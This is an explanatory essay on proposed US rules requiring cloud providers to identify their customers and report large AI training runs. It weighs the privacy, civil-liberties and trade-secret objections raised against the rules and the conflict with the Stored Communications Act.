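# Privacy, civil liberties and trade-secret objections to identifying cloud computing customers

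## What customer screening asks of a cloud provider, and who objects

Customer screening, also called know-your-customer or KYC, means checking who a customer is before or while serving them. Banks do it routinely. Governments now want cloud computing companies to do it too, because those companies rent out compute, the processing power developers use to train and run AI models. In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, proposed that American providers verify the identity of every foreign customer and report those who train certain large AI models. Critics replied that the government would end up with files on people who aren't suspected of anything, and some worry that these files could reveal AI companies' plans.

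The service at issue is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which a customer rents processing, storage or networks and runs the software it chooses. Unlike a chatbot user, who gets a program that another company wrote and operates, an IaaS customer gets something closer to an empty computer and may use it to host a shop's website, run a weather model or store stolen files. AI developers rent on a far larger scale. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which favors a regulatory role for cloud companies, explains that the most advanced models need data centers with tens of thousands of specialized chips, and that the upfront cost leads many developers to rent. Others own their data centers or work closely with a company that does, as OpenAI has with Microsoft.

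Governments want to identify cloud customers for two main reasons. The first is to combat crime and espionage. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), foreign hackers rent American servers for theft or spying and move to new ones before investigators catch up, sometimes through foreign resellers who may not track identity at all. BIS also worried that these hackers could rent enough compute to train models that automate their attacks. The second reason is to enforce export controls, since a company that may not buy an advanced chip can rent one. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) presents a new rule as closing that route. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by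 the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a license requirement for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another arms-embargoed country. A customer's name and address will not settle who ultimately owns it. A week after the rule took effect, Haslam's *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* (2026) reported that one of the two companies had changed its name after Washington blacklisted its Chinese parent.

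### What the provider already knows

When BIS asked in 2021 what providers collected, commenters described no uniform practice beyond requiring an email address and a means of payment to open an account. Providers collect more as the customer uses the service. Heim and colleagues, who read providers' privacy policies and interviewed six providers, found that they commonly hold names, billing addresses, card details, and the internet addresses and times of each login. For billing, providers record which hardware a customer ordered and for how many hours. To run their data centers, they measure power draw and the traffic between machines, and some also log how heavily each chip is used. They typically cannot inspect or retain the customer's code and training data. AWS's *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act*, a page by Amazon's cloud division, tells customers that its hardware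 prevents even Amazon's own operators from accessing their workloads.

Law and company practice draw roughly the same line between subscriber records and content. Subscriber records are what a provider holds about a customer, such as name, address, payment details and login addresses. Content is what the customer stores or sends, such as files, messages or a trained model. Google's *Requests for User Information FAQs* put a third category between them, transactional records that are not content, such as the sender and date of an email. Measurements of power draw and chip use probably belong in this third category.

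Those in-between records can be revealing. Take an invented customer, a start-up in Lisbon that rents 2,000 AI chips from an American provider for 60 days. The bill shows 2,880,000 chip-hours. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, the start-up cannot have used more than

2,000 × 10^15 × 5,184,000 seconds ≈ 10^25 operations,

and the provider knows this ceiling without opening a single file. It can often guess the purpose as well. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers, trained on chip-level measurements, that told AI workloads apart across ten model designs with 95% accuracy, and others that did similarly well on scientific computing jobs from power draw alone. They warn that these results came from tidy research data, and that a 5% error rate may be far too high when each mistake could send an innocent customer's name to a regulator. Both points matter to the privacy argument: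 "we never look at your files" is a true and important promise, but it leaves a good deal uncovered.

### Four acts that the dispute often merges

Screening can involve collecting identity data, keeping it, handing it over on demand, and reporting it routinely. A law can require any of the first three without the fourth, and the objections to each are different.

The Lisbon start-up first gives a company name, an address and a card number, as it would today. The 2024 proposal would require each provider to write a customer identification program (CIP), a procedure for checking such answers and finding the customer's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, expect little difficulty in collecting ownership details, since a company has usually given its bank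 the same ones. That seems right for a firm renting 2,000 chips, but less so for a student renting one server. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a non-profit that works on privacy and surveillance, pointed out that a provider can only pick out foreigners by asking everybody, including Americans. Because a driver's license does not prove citizenship or permanent residence, providers would tend to ask for passports and green cards.

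After 60 days the start-up has its model and closes the account. Under the 2024 proposal, the provider would keep the start-up's file for another two years. Heim and colleagues want records kept so that investigators can work out who built the system responsible for an accident or attack. But a thief who broke into the provider's systems in month 20 would get the start-up's card number and login history, even if no official had ever asked for them. A rule can require providers to collect information without storing it. CDT, for example, suggests that providers check Americans' identity documents and promptly destroy them.

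Suppose the police trace a phishing campaign to a network address that the provider had assigned to the start-up's machines, and an investigator serves the provider with legal process (a subpoena, court order or warrant that compels a company to hand over records). This kind of disclosure, called disclosure on demand, concerns a particular account that somebody had a reason to look at, and the provider's lawyers can object to the demand. The investigators may not tell the start-up, because federal law doesn't require an agency that obtains only records to notify the customer. AWS says it notifies customers of demands for their content where the law allows.

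In the last case, routine reporting, the provider learns that the start-up's training run, the continuous computation that produces its model, fits a technical description in a regulation. It then sends the government the start-up's identity and details of the run, though there is no phishing campaign or investigator involved. Officials learn about the customer before deciding whether it interests them. CDT's legal objection is only to this reporting. It accepts that a duty to keep records is lawful under the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 statute on data held by service providers, but argues that a duty to report them would force many providers to break the Act. Heim and colleagues, who support oversight, also treat reporting as separate from record keeping. They suggest giving regulators high-level usage figures on request and keeping detailed records confidential unless enforcement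 or a court case requires them.

### Subpoena, court order and warrant

How much disclosure "on demand" protects a customer depends on what the government must show first. The rules are in section 2703 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, part of the Stored Communications Act. The section covers "remote computing services", a 1986 term that the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022) applies to cloud providers.

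| Legal process | Who issues it | What the government must show | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | An agency with statutory power to do so, or a grand jury or trial process | Relevance to an investigation, usually without a judge's prior approval | Name, address, session times, length and type of service, assigned network addresses, means of payment |
| Court order | A judge | "Specific and articulable facts" giving reasonable grounds to think the records relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation | Other records about the customer |
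| Warrant | A judge | Probable cause to believe that a crime occurred and that evidence of it is in the place searched | Content, as well as any of the records above |

The statute's text is looser about content than the table suggests. It lets an agency obtain some stored content from a remote computing service with a subpoena or court order if the agency notifies the customer first. However, Microsoft, Google and AWS all say that the authorities need a warrant for content, and a federal appeals court has held that the Constitution requires one for email.

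An investigator needs only a subpoena to learn who pays for the Lisbon start-up's account, with what card, and since when, but needs a warrant to obtain its training data and finished model. The statute does not list power readings among the records available by subpoena, so on its wording an investigator would need at least a court order for them. The list does include session times and assigned network addresses, but CDT argues that the addresses a customer logs in from may require a court order.

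Subpoenas, the easiest legal process to obtain, have also been the most common. In Google's *Transparency Report* for the second half of 2012, they made up 68% of US government requests, and warrants made up 22%. Those figures are old and mostly concern email users rather than companies renting servers. The best recent numbers for business customers are in Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report*. In the second half of 2025, Microsoft received 27,412 law-enforcement requests about consumers and 190 about enterprise customers, a group that includes any organization with a subscription to Azure, its cloud service. It had to provide content in 45 of the 190 cases and only other records in another 49. In the remaining 96, it rejected the request, found no data, or sent the authorities to the customer instead, or the request was withdrawn.

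Microsoft adds that none of these disclosures included content that a commercial, public-sector or educational customer kept in Azure. But Azure customers may still be among the 49 cases involving names and login records, the kind of data that screening would increase. The count also excludes national-security demands, which US law lets companies publish only in broad ranges. One kind, the national security letter, can compel a company to disclose basic subscriber information but not content.

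A warrant served on a cloud provider yields only the data the provider can decrypt. *Microsoft Hands US Gov't Encryption Keys Amid Festering European Data Sovereignty Tensions* (McCann, January 2026) reported that Microsoft had complied with a federal warrant for the keys to three encrypted laptops, reportedly the first time it had given such keys to law enforcement. A customer that alone holds its keys avoids this risk for its files, but it cannot hide its bill from the provider that issues it.

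### Three kinds of objection

The complaints that people tend to call "privacy" are of at least three kinds. Privacy in the strict sense concerns information about individuals, such as a founder's passport, home address and login history. Collecting and keeping this information puts them at risk even without government involvement, because a careless employee or a security breach could expose it. The civil-liberties objection concerns state power. It applies even to a perfectly secure database if officials can search it without a reason to suspect anyone, or if people who need anonymity, such as dissidents, stop using the service. Commercial secrecy concerns companies' plans. Founders who don't mind their names being known may still object strongly to a competitor learning that they have just rented 2,000 chips for two months.

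These objections call for different remedies. Deleting documents early helps the founder but does little for a company whose training run the government has already heard about. Requiring a court order addresses much of the civil-liberties complaint but does not reduce the risk of theft from the provider.

CDT makes the first two arguments and supports the government's aim of stopping foreign hackers. It says a leaked identity file could endanger customers such as journalists, dissidents and business people who often travel abroad. CDT is mainly concerned about precedent. It has spent more than 25 years opposing unwarranted government access to communications data, and a rule that lets an agency receive subscriber records without legal process would weaken that position well beyond AI.

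Cloud companies have more mixed motives. They would pay for the checks, face penalties for mistakes, and might have to choose between complying with an American reporting duty and European data-protection law. Most of those who commented on compliance in 2021 expected substantial costs, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, and some predicted that a power to cut off foreign customers would drive business to foreign providers. Because cloud companies depend on customers' trust, they have an interest in presenting this commercial worry as a defense of their customers, though the worry may still be correct. The industry is also not uniformly hostile. Heim and colleagues list Microsoft alongside their own earlier work as a source for the idea of verifying customers who rent enough hardware to train a frontier model.

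The main issue for AI developers is secrecy. Egan and Heim predicted a "significant industry backlash" against any requirement that seriously affected privacy, because so much proprietary information goes into an advanced model. They answer that screening needs only the size of the order, which the provider already knows. This is a good reply to the fear that somebody will read the code, but a weaker one to the fear of disclosure to new parties, since a supplier learns a customer's plans under contract and an agency would receive them by regulation. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report by The Information that the chipmaker Nvidia now requires smaller cloud companies to disclose their customers and each one's capacity needs before it allocates chips. If the report is right, some developers' plans already reach a company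 with which they have no contract.

Foreign governments care about who holds the customer's file. Some support oversight in principle, and Heim and colleagues count China, the European Union and the United Kingdom among the jurisdictions seeking new reporting duties for AI firms and compute providers. But an American rule would send details about their companies, and perhaps their own agencies, to Washington. McCann describes growing European reluctance to store data with US providers, and European providers would gain business if customers left. In response to such fears, Microsoft's *CLOUD Act What it is and is not* states that the 2018 law on data held abroad does not permit the United States to conduct economic espionage or access foreign companies' trade secrets. That assurance covers demands made under that law, but not a regulation under which the Lisbon start-up's provider reported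 the training run to the Commerce Department without being asked.

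## The 2024 US proposal to identify cloud customers and the comments against it

In January 2024, BIS proposed a rule that combined executive orders from presidents of both parties. Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, the day before he left office. It instructed the Secretary of Commerce to propose identity checks on the foreign customers of American IaaS providers. Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for a report to the government whenever a foreign customer trains a large AI model that could help in cyberattacks. It also extended the identity checks to foreign resellers, companies abroad that buy American cloud capacity and sell it on. BIS took comments on the proposal until April 29, 2024.

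Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, and SIIA (2024), a trade association of software and information companies, asked for separate rules on identity checks and AI reporting. SIIA argued that officials and industry had discussed identity checks at length but AI reporting hardly at all. The Biden administration ended without issuing a final rule. On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Order 14110, the source of the training-run reports and the reseller checks, but he left his own 2021 order in place, so the instruction to propose identity checks survived. BIS's later rule on remote access to advanced chips is a separate measure.

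### What the draft would require

Before opening an account for the Lisbon start-up, an American provider would have to obtain its legal name and any trading names, its main address, its country of incorporation, the places from which it will use the service, an email address and a phone number. The provider would also need payment details, including the card number or cryptocurrency wallet address, and would have to record the network address, date and time whenever someone used or administered the account. It would need the same details for every foreign beneficial owner, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines as a person who exercises "substantial control" over the customer or holds at least 25% of it. BIS left out national identification numbers because commenters had persuaded it that checking them would be too burdensome.

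The provider would then verify these details, through documents, other means or both, until it reasonably believed that it knew who the customer was. It would keep the file for at least two years after the account was closed or last used, so that investigators could still obtain it if they came to suspect the account. The file would stay with the provider, which would send BIS a yearly certification describing how the program works and giving the number of customers and some details of each foreign account it had failed to verify.

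Training runs are the exception, and the provider would have to report them to BIS within 15 calendar days of the transaction or of learning of it. The report would include the start-up's identity details, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, and information on its training and security practices. The duty would apply to models with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity", under technical conditions that BIS would set later. CDT objected that models able to write code or plausible text already fit that description, so almost any large training run by a foreigner might qualify. SIIA added that a provider normally sees only how much compute a customer uses and on what hardware, not what the model can do.

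A provider that failed to comply would face a civil penalty of up to $250,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If the Lisbon start-up paid $2 for each of its 2,880,000 chip-hours, its bill would be $5.76 million, and the provider's maximum civil penalty for not reporting the transaction would be about $11.5 million. Willful violations would carry fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. With penalties this large, a sensible compliance department will collect too much information rather than too little, and most of the privacy objections are based on that expectation.

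### How a check on foreigners reaches Americans

BIS's proposal would require providers to verify the identities of foreign customers only. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, from ITIF, a think tank that generally favors the technology industry's growth, argued, as CDT did, that providers would have to check Americans too, since any foreign hacker could otherwise claim to be one. The draft would require "reasonable due diligence" on the true identity of anyone who claims to be a US person. BIS accepted that providers would collect basic details from all prospective customers, but said they would verify only the foreign ones.

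The second half depends on what counts as due diligence. In CDT's view, a driver's license would not be enough to show that a customer isn't foreign, because foreign visitors can get one.

CDT's argument defines "US person" too narrowly. It includes only citizens, green-card holders and American companies, but the draft also counts "any person located in the United States". A Brazilian student in Ohio is therefore a US person under the rule. Her Ohio license is decent evidence of that but not proof, since she keeps it when she flies home. If she showed her passport instead, the provider would take her for a foreign person even while she was living in Ohio. The wider definition spares some foreigners the full check, but it makes it harder for providers to tell who is a US person, because no common identity document shows where someone is now.

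CDT also argues that providers would keep scans of customers' documents, because that is the easiest way to satisfy auditors that they checked them. This prediction is plausible, but the draft doesn't require it for Americans. Its record-keeping duties cover foreign customers and foreign owners, and BIS asked for comments on whether to require secure deletion of data about accounts that only Americans own and use. Under the draft, providers could hardly avoid collecting information from Americans, but a sentence or two in the final rule could prevent them from storing Americans' documents for long.

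Trade groups also objected to over-collection on legal grounds. The orders rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president regulate transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. CCIA argued in *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* that a rule requiring an American to identify herself to an American company regulates a purely domestic transaction and so exceeds the Act. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents web hosts, data centers and other internet companies, made the same argument. CCIA and others separately raised the conflict with the Stored Communications Act or the Fourth Amendment. A defender of the draft could answer that providers must determine which customers are foreign before the government can regulate them, but that answer gets weaker the more information providers must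 collect from Americans before exempting them.

The number of Americans affected would depend on what counts as IaaS. The draft covers services, including free trials, on which a customer can run software that is "not predefined". The Internet Infrastructure Coalition warned that this could include blogs and folders of family photos. The photo example is weak, since the owner only stores files there. But BIS gave grounds for the concern by stating that its definition would cover content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their visitors, and proxy services, which relay a user's traffic. The Coalition pointed out that customers of these services don't install software of their own choosing either. If BIS meant proxies to include virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic and hide where it comes from, the rule would affect many people who have never rented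 a server.

### Journalists, dissidents and the resellers abroad

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that identity checks would fall hardest on users under repressive regimes, who rely on VPNs, forums and file-transfer services to stay anonymous. Nearly all of these users are foreign, so they would face the full check, and a provider that couldn't verify them might have to turn them away. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, human-rights groups and academics, extended the concern to civil-society organizations and marginalized people around the world in its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024). It expects governments to order providers to hand over the customer files the rule would make them keep.

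The most concrete danger comes from foreign resellers, which would have to keep the same file as American providers, for the same two years, under their own countries' laws. An opposition editor who rents a server from a local company that resells American capacity might today sign up with a throwaway email address and pay in cryptocurrency. Under the draft, the company would hold her legal name, her street address and a log of every time she connected, and her own police could demand all of it without asking US authorities. CCIA raised this possibility, and BIS's discussion of record-keeping doesn't address it. The draft limits third-party access except where it is "lawful", which offers no protection against a government that can legalize the access. The revocation of Order 14110 removed the mandate for this part of the proposal, so a rule based only on the 2021 order might avoid the problem.

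CCIA also claims that foreign governments would copy the American rule and use it against dissidents, journalists and human-rights workers. This is harder to assess because CCIA gives no example. India had already ordered cloud and VPN companies to register their customers in 2022, so governments evidently don't need an American model. But an American rule could make it awkward for US diplomats to object to similar rules abroad.

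### Whether the checks would catch anyone

BIS wanted identity files mainly so that investigators could trace attackers who keep moving between rented servers. It added that knowing who is behind an account helps officials identify victims and defend their networks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* says attackers use this tactic partly because traffic from a rented American server looks domestic, so defenders are less likely to block it. BIS refused to exempt small providers because it feared attackers would use them to get in. But it admitted that it couldn't calculate how many attacks target the industry or put a dollar value on the rule's benefits.

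BIS received 21 comments when it first consulted on the idea in 2021. It reports that commenters generally favored verifying all prospective customers, though some doubted that this would work. A few opposed any exemptions. Many wanted the rule to help law enforcement obtain records of who owns internet domain names, which European data-protection law had made harder to get. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cites a 2022 filing by the Motion Picture Association, which represents film studios, that proposed applying the rule to domain registrars, online advertising services and payment processors. These comments lend some weight to the worry about precedent, because they sought to extend the identity checks well beyond rented servers before BIS had even drafted them.

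Opponents of the 2024 proposal mostly shared BIS's aim but argued that the checks would not achieve it. Voci observed that the program depends on malicious actors telling the truth about who and where they are. They can use stolen identities, send a front company or take over an account that someone else opened honestly. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a robust criminal market in stolen cloud credentials, often for dormant accounts, and a check at sign-up does not prevent an account from being hijacked later. SIIA added that false papers could make matters worse by making it harder for investigators to identify who was behind an attack.

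The argument that identity checks won't stop attackers is persuasive for state-backed hackers, who can buy good forgeries and prepare patiently. It is less persuasive for small-time phishing gangs, for which using a stolen passport adds expense and risk. Banks' identity checks don't stop money laundering either, but few people think banks should therefore offer anonymous accounts. Neither side provides a measurement of how many attackers a check would deter.

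Most of the opposing letters relied on the president's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a panel of industry executives. The White House commissioned the committee's study in December 2022, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *NSTAC report details abuse of domestic infrastructure findings and recommendations*. NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023), as quoted by the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, concluded that the identity checks in Order 13984 "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign attackers and might cause friction with allies. The committee approved the text unanimously, as Edwards (2024) reported in *White House Advisory Committee Recommends Ways to Combat Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure*.

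A presidential committee's rejection of a presidential order deserves attention, but this committee had an interest in the outcome. At its May meeting, NSTAC (2023) scheduled a progress report from the study's two chairs, Stephen Schmidt of Amazon and Hock Tan of Broadcom. Amazon runs one of the largest cloud businesses and would have had to carry out the checks. Its executives also know far better than most officials how attackers open accounts, so their view may be both self-interested and right. The committee relied on judgment rather than a test, and it noted that nobody had briefed it on any rigorous study of the trade-offs between policies for telling foreign abusers from domestic ones. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition nevertheless presents the finding as proof that the checks would fail, while SIIA reads it more modestly, as saying that their usefulness was unclear at best.

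The finding also came four months before the draft and concerned a scheme that included national identification information. BIS dropped the identification numbers, which answers some of the privacy objection but makes the checks easier to fool, so the committee would probably not have viewed the revised version more favorably.

### Thirty-nine dollars or thousands

BIS estimated that an employee would take 20 minutes, on average, to identify and verify a customer and file the record. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition puts BIS's estimated cost per check at $39 and compares it with a 2022 survey of global banks by Fenergo, a company that sells compliance software. Banks in that survey took 31 to 210 days to review a customer and spent $500 to $4,500 per review. On those figures, BIS's estimate was too low by a factor of 13 to 115.

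The two numbers probably measure different kinds of work. The Coalition also reports that nearly all the surveyed banks had 500 to 3,000 people on this work, and that most completed 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month. Even 500 people completing 4,000 reviews would average only eight each per month. That is too slow for opening ordinary accounts, so these are presumably reviews of companies with complicated ownership. Banks also have to look for money laundering, which means asking about the source of a client's funds and the purpose of the account. Under the draft, a cloud provider would need only a reasonable belief about who the customer is.

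SIIA's estimate has the same weakness. SIIA took the $25 billion that American banks spent on customer checks in 2019, about 5.2% of their revenue, and applied that percentage to the IaaS industry's $48.6 billion to get $2.5 billion a year. Elsewhere in the same letter, SIIA calls opening a bank account "vastly different" from opening a cloud account. Voci also tells the government not to compare the two industries. If banks are too different to show whether the checks would work for cloud providers, their spending is also a poor basis for estimating the cost.

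BIS's own estimate is still flawed, mainly because of the number of customers it assumes. According to the Coalition, BIS assumed that each provider would have between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year to check. BIS's highest figure for running the checks, about $71.5 million a year, matches 1,837 firms doing 1,000 checks each at just under $39 per check. Yet BIS observed that four large providers dominate the market, and a company of that size surely signs up more than three customers a day. If one of them had a million new accounts a year, checking them at 20 minutes each would take 333,000 hours and cost that company $39 million. BIS put the cost to the whole industry, including paperwork and training, between $270,672 and $171.7 million. Such a wide range suggests that BIS didn't know how many firms or customers the rule would cover.

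BIS also seems to have underestimated the one-off costs, allowing about two weeks of a manager's time to design a program. One member of the Coalition estimated that a smaller provider would need at least a year of engineering and more than $1 million, because its sign-up page was built to take payments and cannot check passports. That member has an interest in the outcome, but its rough estimate seems more realistic, given how much work it takes a company to replace its billing system. Such costs weigh most on small providers. CCIA warned that they could also end free services that many small businesses and civil-society groups rely on, such as protection against attacks that flood a website with traffic.

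### What happened to identity files elsewhere

Several commenters predicted that thieves would target the new identity files. The Consumer Choice Center, in *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024), called them a "high-value target", and ITIF singled out scanned identity documents. Two breaches in the following year, neither at a cloud provider, allow a rough test of this prediction.

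In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas customer-support workers to copy its records. The theft affected 69,461 people. The stolen data included names, home addresses, phone numbers, account balances, partial Social Security and bank account numbers, and images of driver's licenses and passports. Coinbase held the identity documents because financial regulations require it to verify who its customers are, and BIS proposed the same kind of duty for cloud companies.

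In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that an intruder had broken into a contractor that handled its customer support. The breach may have exposed photos of government identity documents from about 70,000 users, who had sent them in to appeal decisions about their age. Discord collected the photos only because it had to tell adults from children, much as a cloud provider would have to tell Americans from foreigners.

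Both cases support the claim that companies lose identity documents they collected for a check and then kept. They are weaker evidence that the documents attracted the thieves. By Coinbase's account, the criminals wanted a list of customers they could call, posing as the company, to trick them out of their cryptocurrency. A list of people with money would tempt thieves even without passport scans. A cloud provider's customer list is harder for a thief to profit from quickly, though a foreign intelligence service might value it more.

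BIS's draft would restrict the files to employees with a need to know and suggests encryption, but these safeguards would do little to stop people like the Coinbase support workers, who had permission to see the data they sold. Storing less data would protect customers better. The draft is better on this point than its critics acknowledged, because it lets a provider keep "a copy or description" of each document. A provider could note that it had checked a Portuguese passport on a certain day and delete the scan, so that thieves couldn't use the image to impersonate the customer elsewhere. This would do less for the opposition editor, whose name, street address and login times would stay in the file for two years after she closed her account.

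## The Stored Communications Act and the CLOUD Act

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids most American providers from voluntarily giving customer records to the government. According to several critics, a provider would break this law by sending BIS the training-run reports described in the agency's 2024 draft, which did not mention the Act.

Salgado and Litt (2024) raised the issue in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, six days before the comment period closed. Neither habitually opposes government access to data. Richard Salgado prosecuted computer crime at the Justice Department and later ran Google's law-enforcement and information-security work, and Robert Litt was general counsel to the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies.

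Their argument starts from the act's definition of a "remote computing service", which section 2711(2) gives as "the provision to the public of computer storage or processing services" over an electronic communications system. BIS defined IaaS in very similar terms, as a service that provides "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources". If an IaaS provider is a remote computing service, section 2702(a)(3) forbids it to give a government body "a record or other information pertaining to" a customer. The act makes exceptions for legal process, the customer's consent and emergencies that threaten life, among others, but not for a regulation that demands reports.

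The draft rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. A regulation or an executive order cannot override a statute, so the reporting duty survives only if the emergency-powers act itself overrides the Stored Communications Act. Salgado and Litt say it does not, because the Stored Communications Act is more specific and came later. They add that Congress could have written an exception for national emergencies and chose not to.

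The Lisbon start-up's name, card details and login addresses are all records about a customer, and its provider would have to report them even without a subpoena.

CDT and BSA (2024) reached the same conclusion within a week. BSA is a software trade association whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because CDT cites Salgado and Litt for the final step and BSA's members would have had to file the reports. However, BSA's analysis is the most detailed, going through the proposed report field by field.

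### What legal process each field would need

| What the provider would report | Legal process needed, according to BSA | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, principal place of business, phone number, means of payment | Subpoena | Little doubt |
| Email address | Subpoena | The statute does not list email addresses, so they must count as a "subscriber number or identity" |
| Network addresses, with the date and time of each access | Subpoena | CDT thinks these may need a court order |
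| Estimated number of operations, start and end dates | Court order, or a warrant if they reveal content | A figure worked out from the bill is hardly content |
| Training practices and cybersecurity practices | Court order, or a warrant if they reveal content | Depends on how the provider found out |

CDT and BSA disagree only about the network addresses. The statute's list of what a subpoena can obtain supports BSA's position, but a log of every login and administrative action can show which city an engineer was in on a given night. A judge could reasonably consider such a log more than basic subscriber information.

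BSA may overstate the need for a warrant. The act protects the "substance, purport, or meaning" of communications, and a provider that opened the start-up's files to learn how it trains its models would certainly be disclosing content. But if the provider sent the start-up a questionnaire, the answers would be messages to the provider and would probably count as ordinary business records. BSA's more practical complaint is that providers usually don't have this information, and that some have signed contracts forbidding them to look for it.

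BIS often could not get any legal process for these fields, because court orders and warrants both depend on a criminal investigation. Training a large model isn't a crime, so if the Lisbon start-up has done nothing else to attract suspicion, no judge could order its provider to hand over the details of the run. The draft would have required providers to routinely report information that the government could not otherwise compel them to disclose.

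### How the Commerce Department could answer

Salgado and Litt discuss the emergency-powers act in a few sentences, but the act's text helps the government more than they suggest. It lets the president require any person "to furnish under oath, in the form of reports or otherwise, complete information" about the transactions it covers. The Treasury Department already uses it to make companies report property they have frozen under sanctions, normally within ten business days. A government lawyer could therefore argue that the act is the more specific statute because it expressly addresses reports on foreign transactions during an emergency.

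Courts faced with two such statutes try to give effect to both. On the critics' reading, the president could still demand reports from banks, exporters, shippers and almost everyone else, but would need legal process for customer records held by providers that the Stored Communications Act covers. On the government's reading, an agency could override the Act's privacy rule by writing a regulation under any emergency the president had declared. Dozens of declared emergencies are usually in force at once, so the government's reading would weaken the Act much more than the critics' reading would weaken the president's emergency powers. The critics probably have the better argument, though the question is closer than they suggest.

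The emergency-powers act also protects people from being sued for obeying it in good faith. Ordinarily, a customer whose provider breaks the Stored Communications Act can sue for at least $1,000. A provider that reported the Lisbon start-up would have a good defense to such a suit, while one that refused would risk the $11.5 million penalty, so most providers would report. Any serious legal challenge would therefore have to come from a company or trade group asking a court to strike down the rule before the reports began. The government could cite the immunity as evidence that Congress expected emergency orders to conflict with other duties, but immunity for obeying an order does not make the order lawful.

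Another possible defense, that IaaS falls outside the 1986 definition of a remote computing service, seems strained. The act never defines "processing services", and someone who rents a bare machine arguably does the processing herself. But the typical remote computing service in 1986 was a company that processed other firms' data on its own computers, and a cloud provider is its closest modern equivalent. The defense works better for colocation, where customers install their own machines in rented space.

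Courts sometimes read the act narrowly. In July 2024 a California appeals court ruled that the act does not protect customers' content that social-media companies use for their own business purposes. Pell and Salgado (2024), in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, argued that the decision upset decades of shared understanding, and the state's supreme court agreed to review it. Even if the reasoning held, it would help BIS little, because cloud providers typically cannot read their customers' files, and the ruling concerned content, whereas most of a training-run report consists of records.

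### Ways around the bar

The consent exception looks the easiest to use. The act allows disclosure with the customer's lawful consent, so a provider could write into its contract that it will report large training runs to the Commerce Department. A general promise to disclose "what the law requires" wouldn't be enough, because here the law forbids the disclosure. An explicit clause is more likely to work, especially in a contract that a company's lawyers have negotiated. But the clause becomes doubtful if BIS orders every provider to include it. The Lisbon start-up would then have to sign it to rent from any American company, and a court might not accept that an agency can avoid a statute by making everyone waive it. CDT is right that the consent exception does not apply to the draft as written, because the draft does not call for consent.

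BIS could instead confine the duty to providers that do not serve "the public", an option CDT mentions. According to the U.S. Justice Department's archived manual, the drafters of the 1986 act thought services open to the public needed stricter regulation than others. A cloud company that sells to anyone with a credit card serves the public, however large a single order is, but a company that builds a data center for one AI developer may not. Those developers are mostly well-known American firms. The government already knows their names, and a rule about foreign customers wouldn't cover them, whereas an obscure foreign start-up is much more likely to use a public cloud.

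An agency could lawfully obtain the basic fields with an administrative subpoena, which it issues under its own statutory power. BIS has this power in export-control matters, so it should be able to subpoena a provider's subscriber records if it suspects a breach of its new rule on remote access to chips. The FBI can also use national security letters, though only in investigations of terrorism or foreign spying. To use either tool, officials must already know whom to ask about, and the training-run reports were meant to provide that information. A subpoena for "all foreign customers who rented more than 2,000 chips" might identify those customers without the reports, but it would resemble what lawyers call a reverse search, in which the government has a company search its whole database for unknown people. Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026)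 relays the law professor Paul Ohm's view that the Stored Communications Act probably doesn't authorize such searches. Ohm was writing mainly about phone locations and search terms, which reveal more about a person than an order for chips, but the legal question is similar.

Congress could remove the statutory conflict by adding one sentence to section 2702. It has already added an exception for threats to life, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and another for certain foreign orders, in 2018. An amendment would not remove any constitutional limits on what companies must hand over. Supporters of reporting would also have to explain to legislators why they need the names of customers whom nobody suspects, and privacy advocates would probably welcome that debate.

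BSA suggests that foreign customers report to the government themselves once they use more than a set amount of compute. The act restricts providers, so customers are free to disclose their own affairs. The provider would only check that a customer had filed a notice, and could refuse to serve one that had not. If the Lisbon start-up didn't file and the provider noticed halfway through the run, the provider could cut it off. But telling BIS would again mean giving the government information about a customer without legal process, which the provider could not do unless the contract or an amendment allowed it.

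### What the act leaves open

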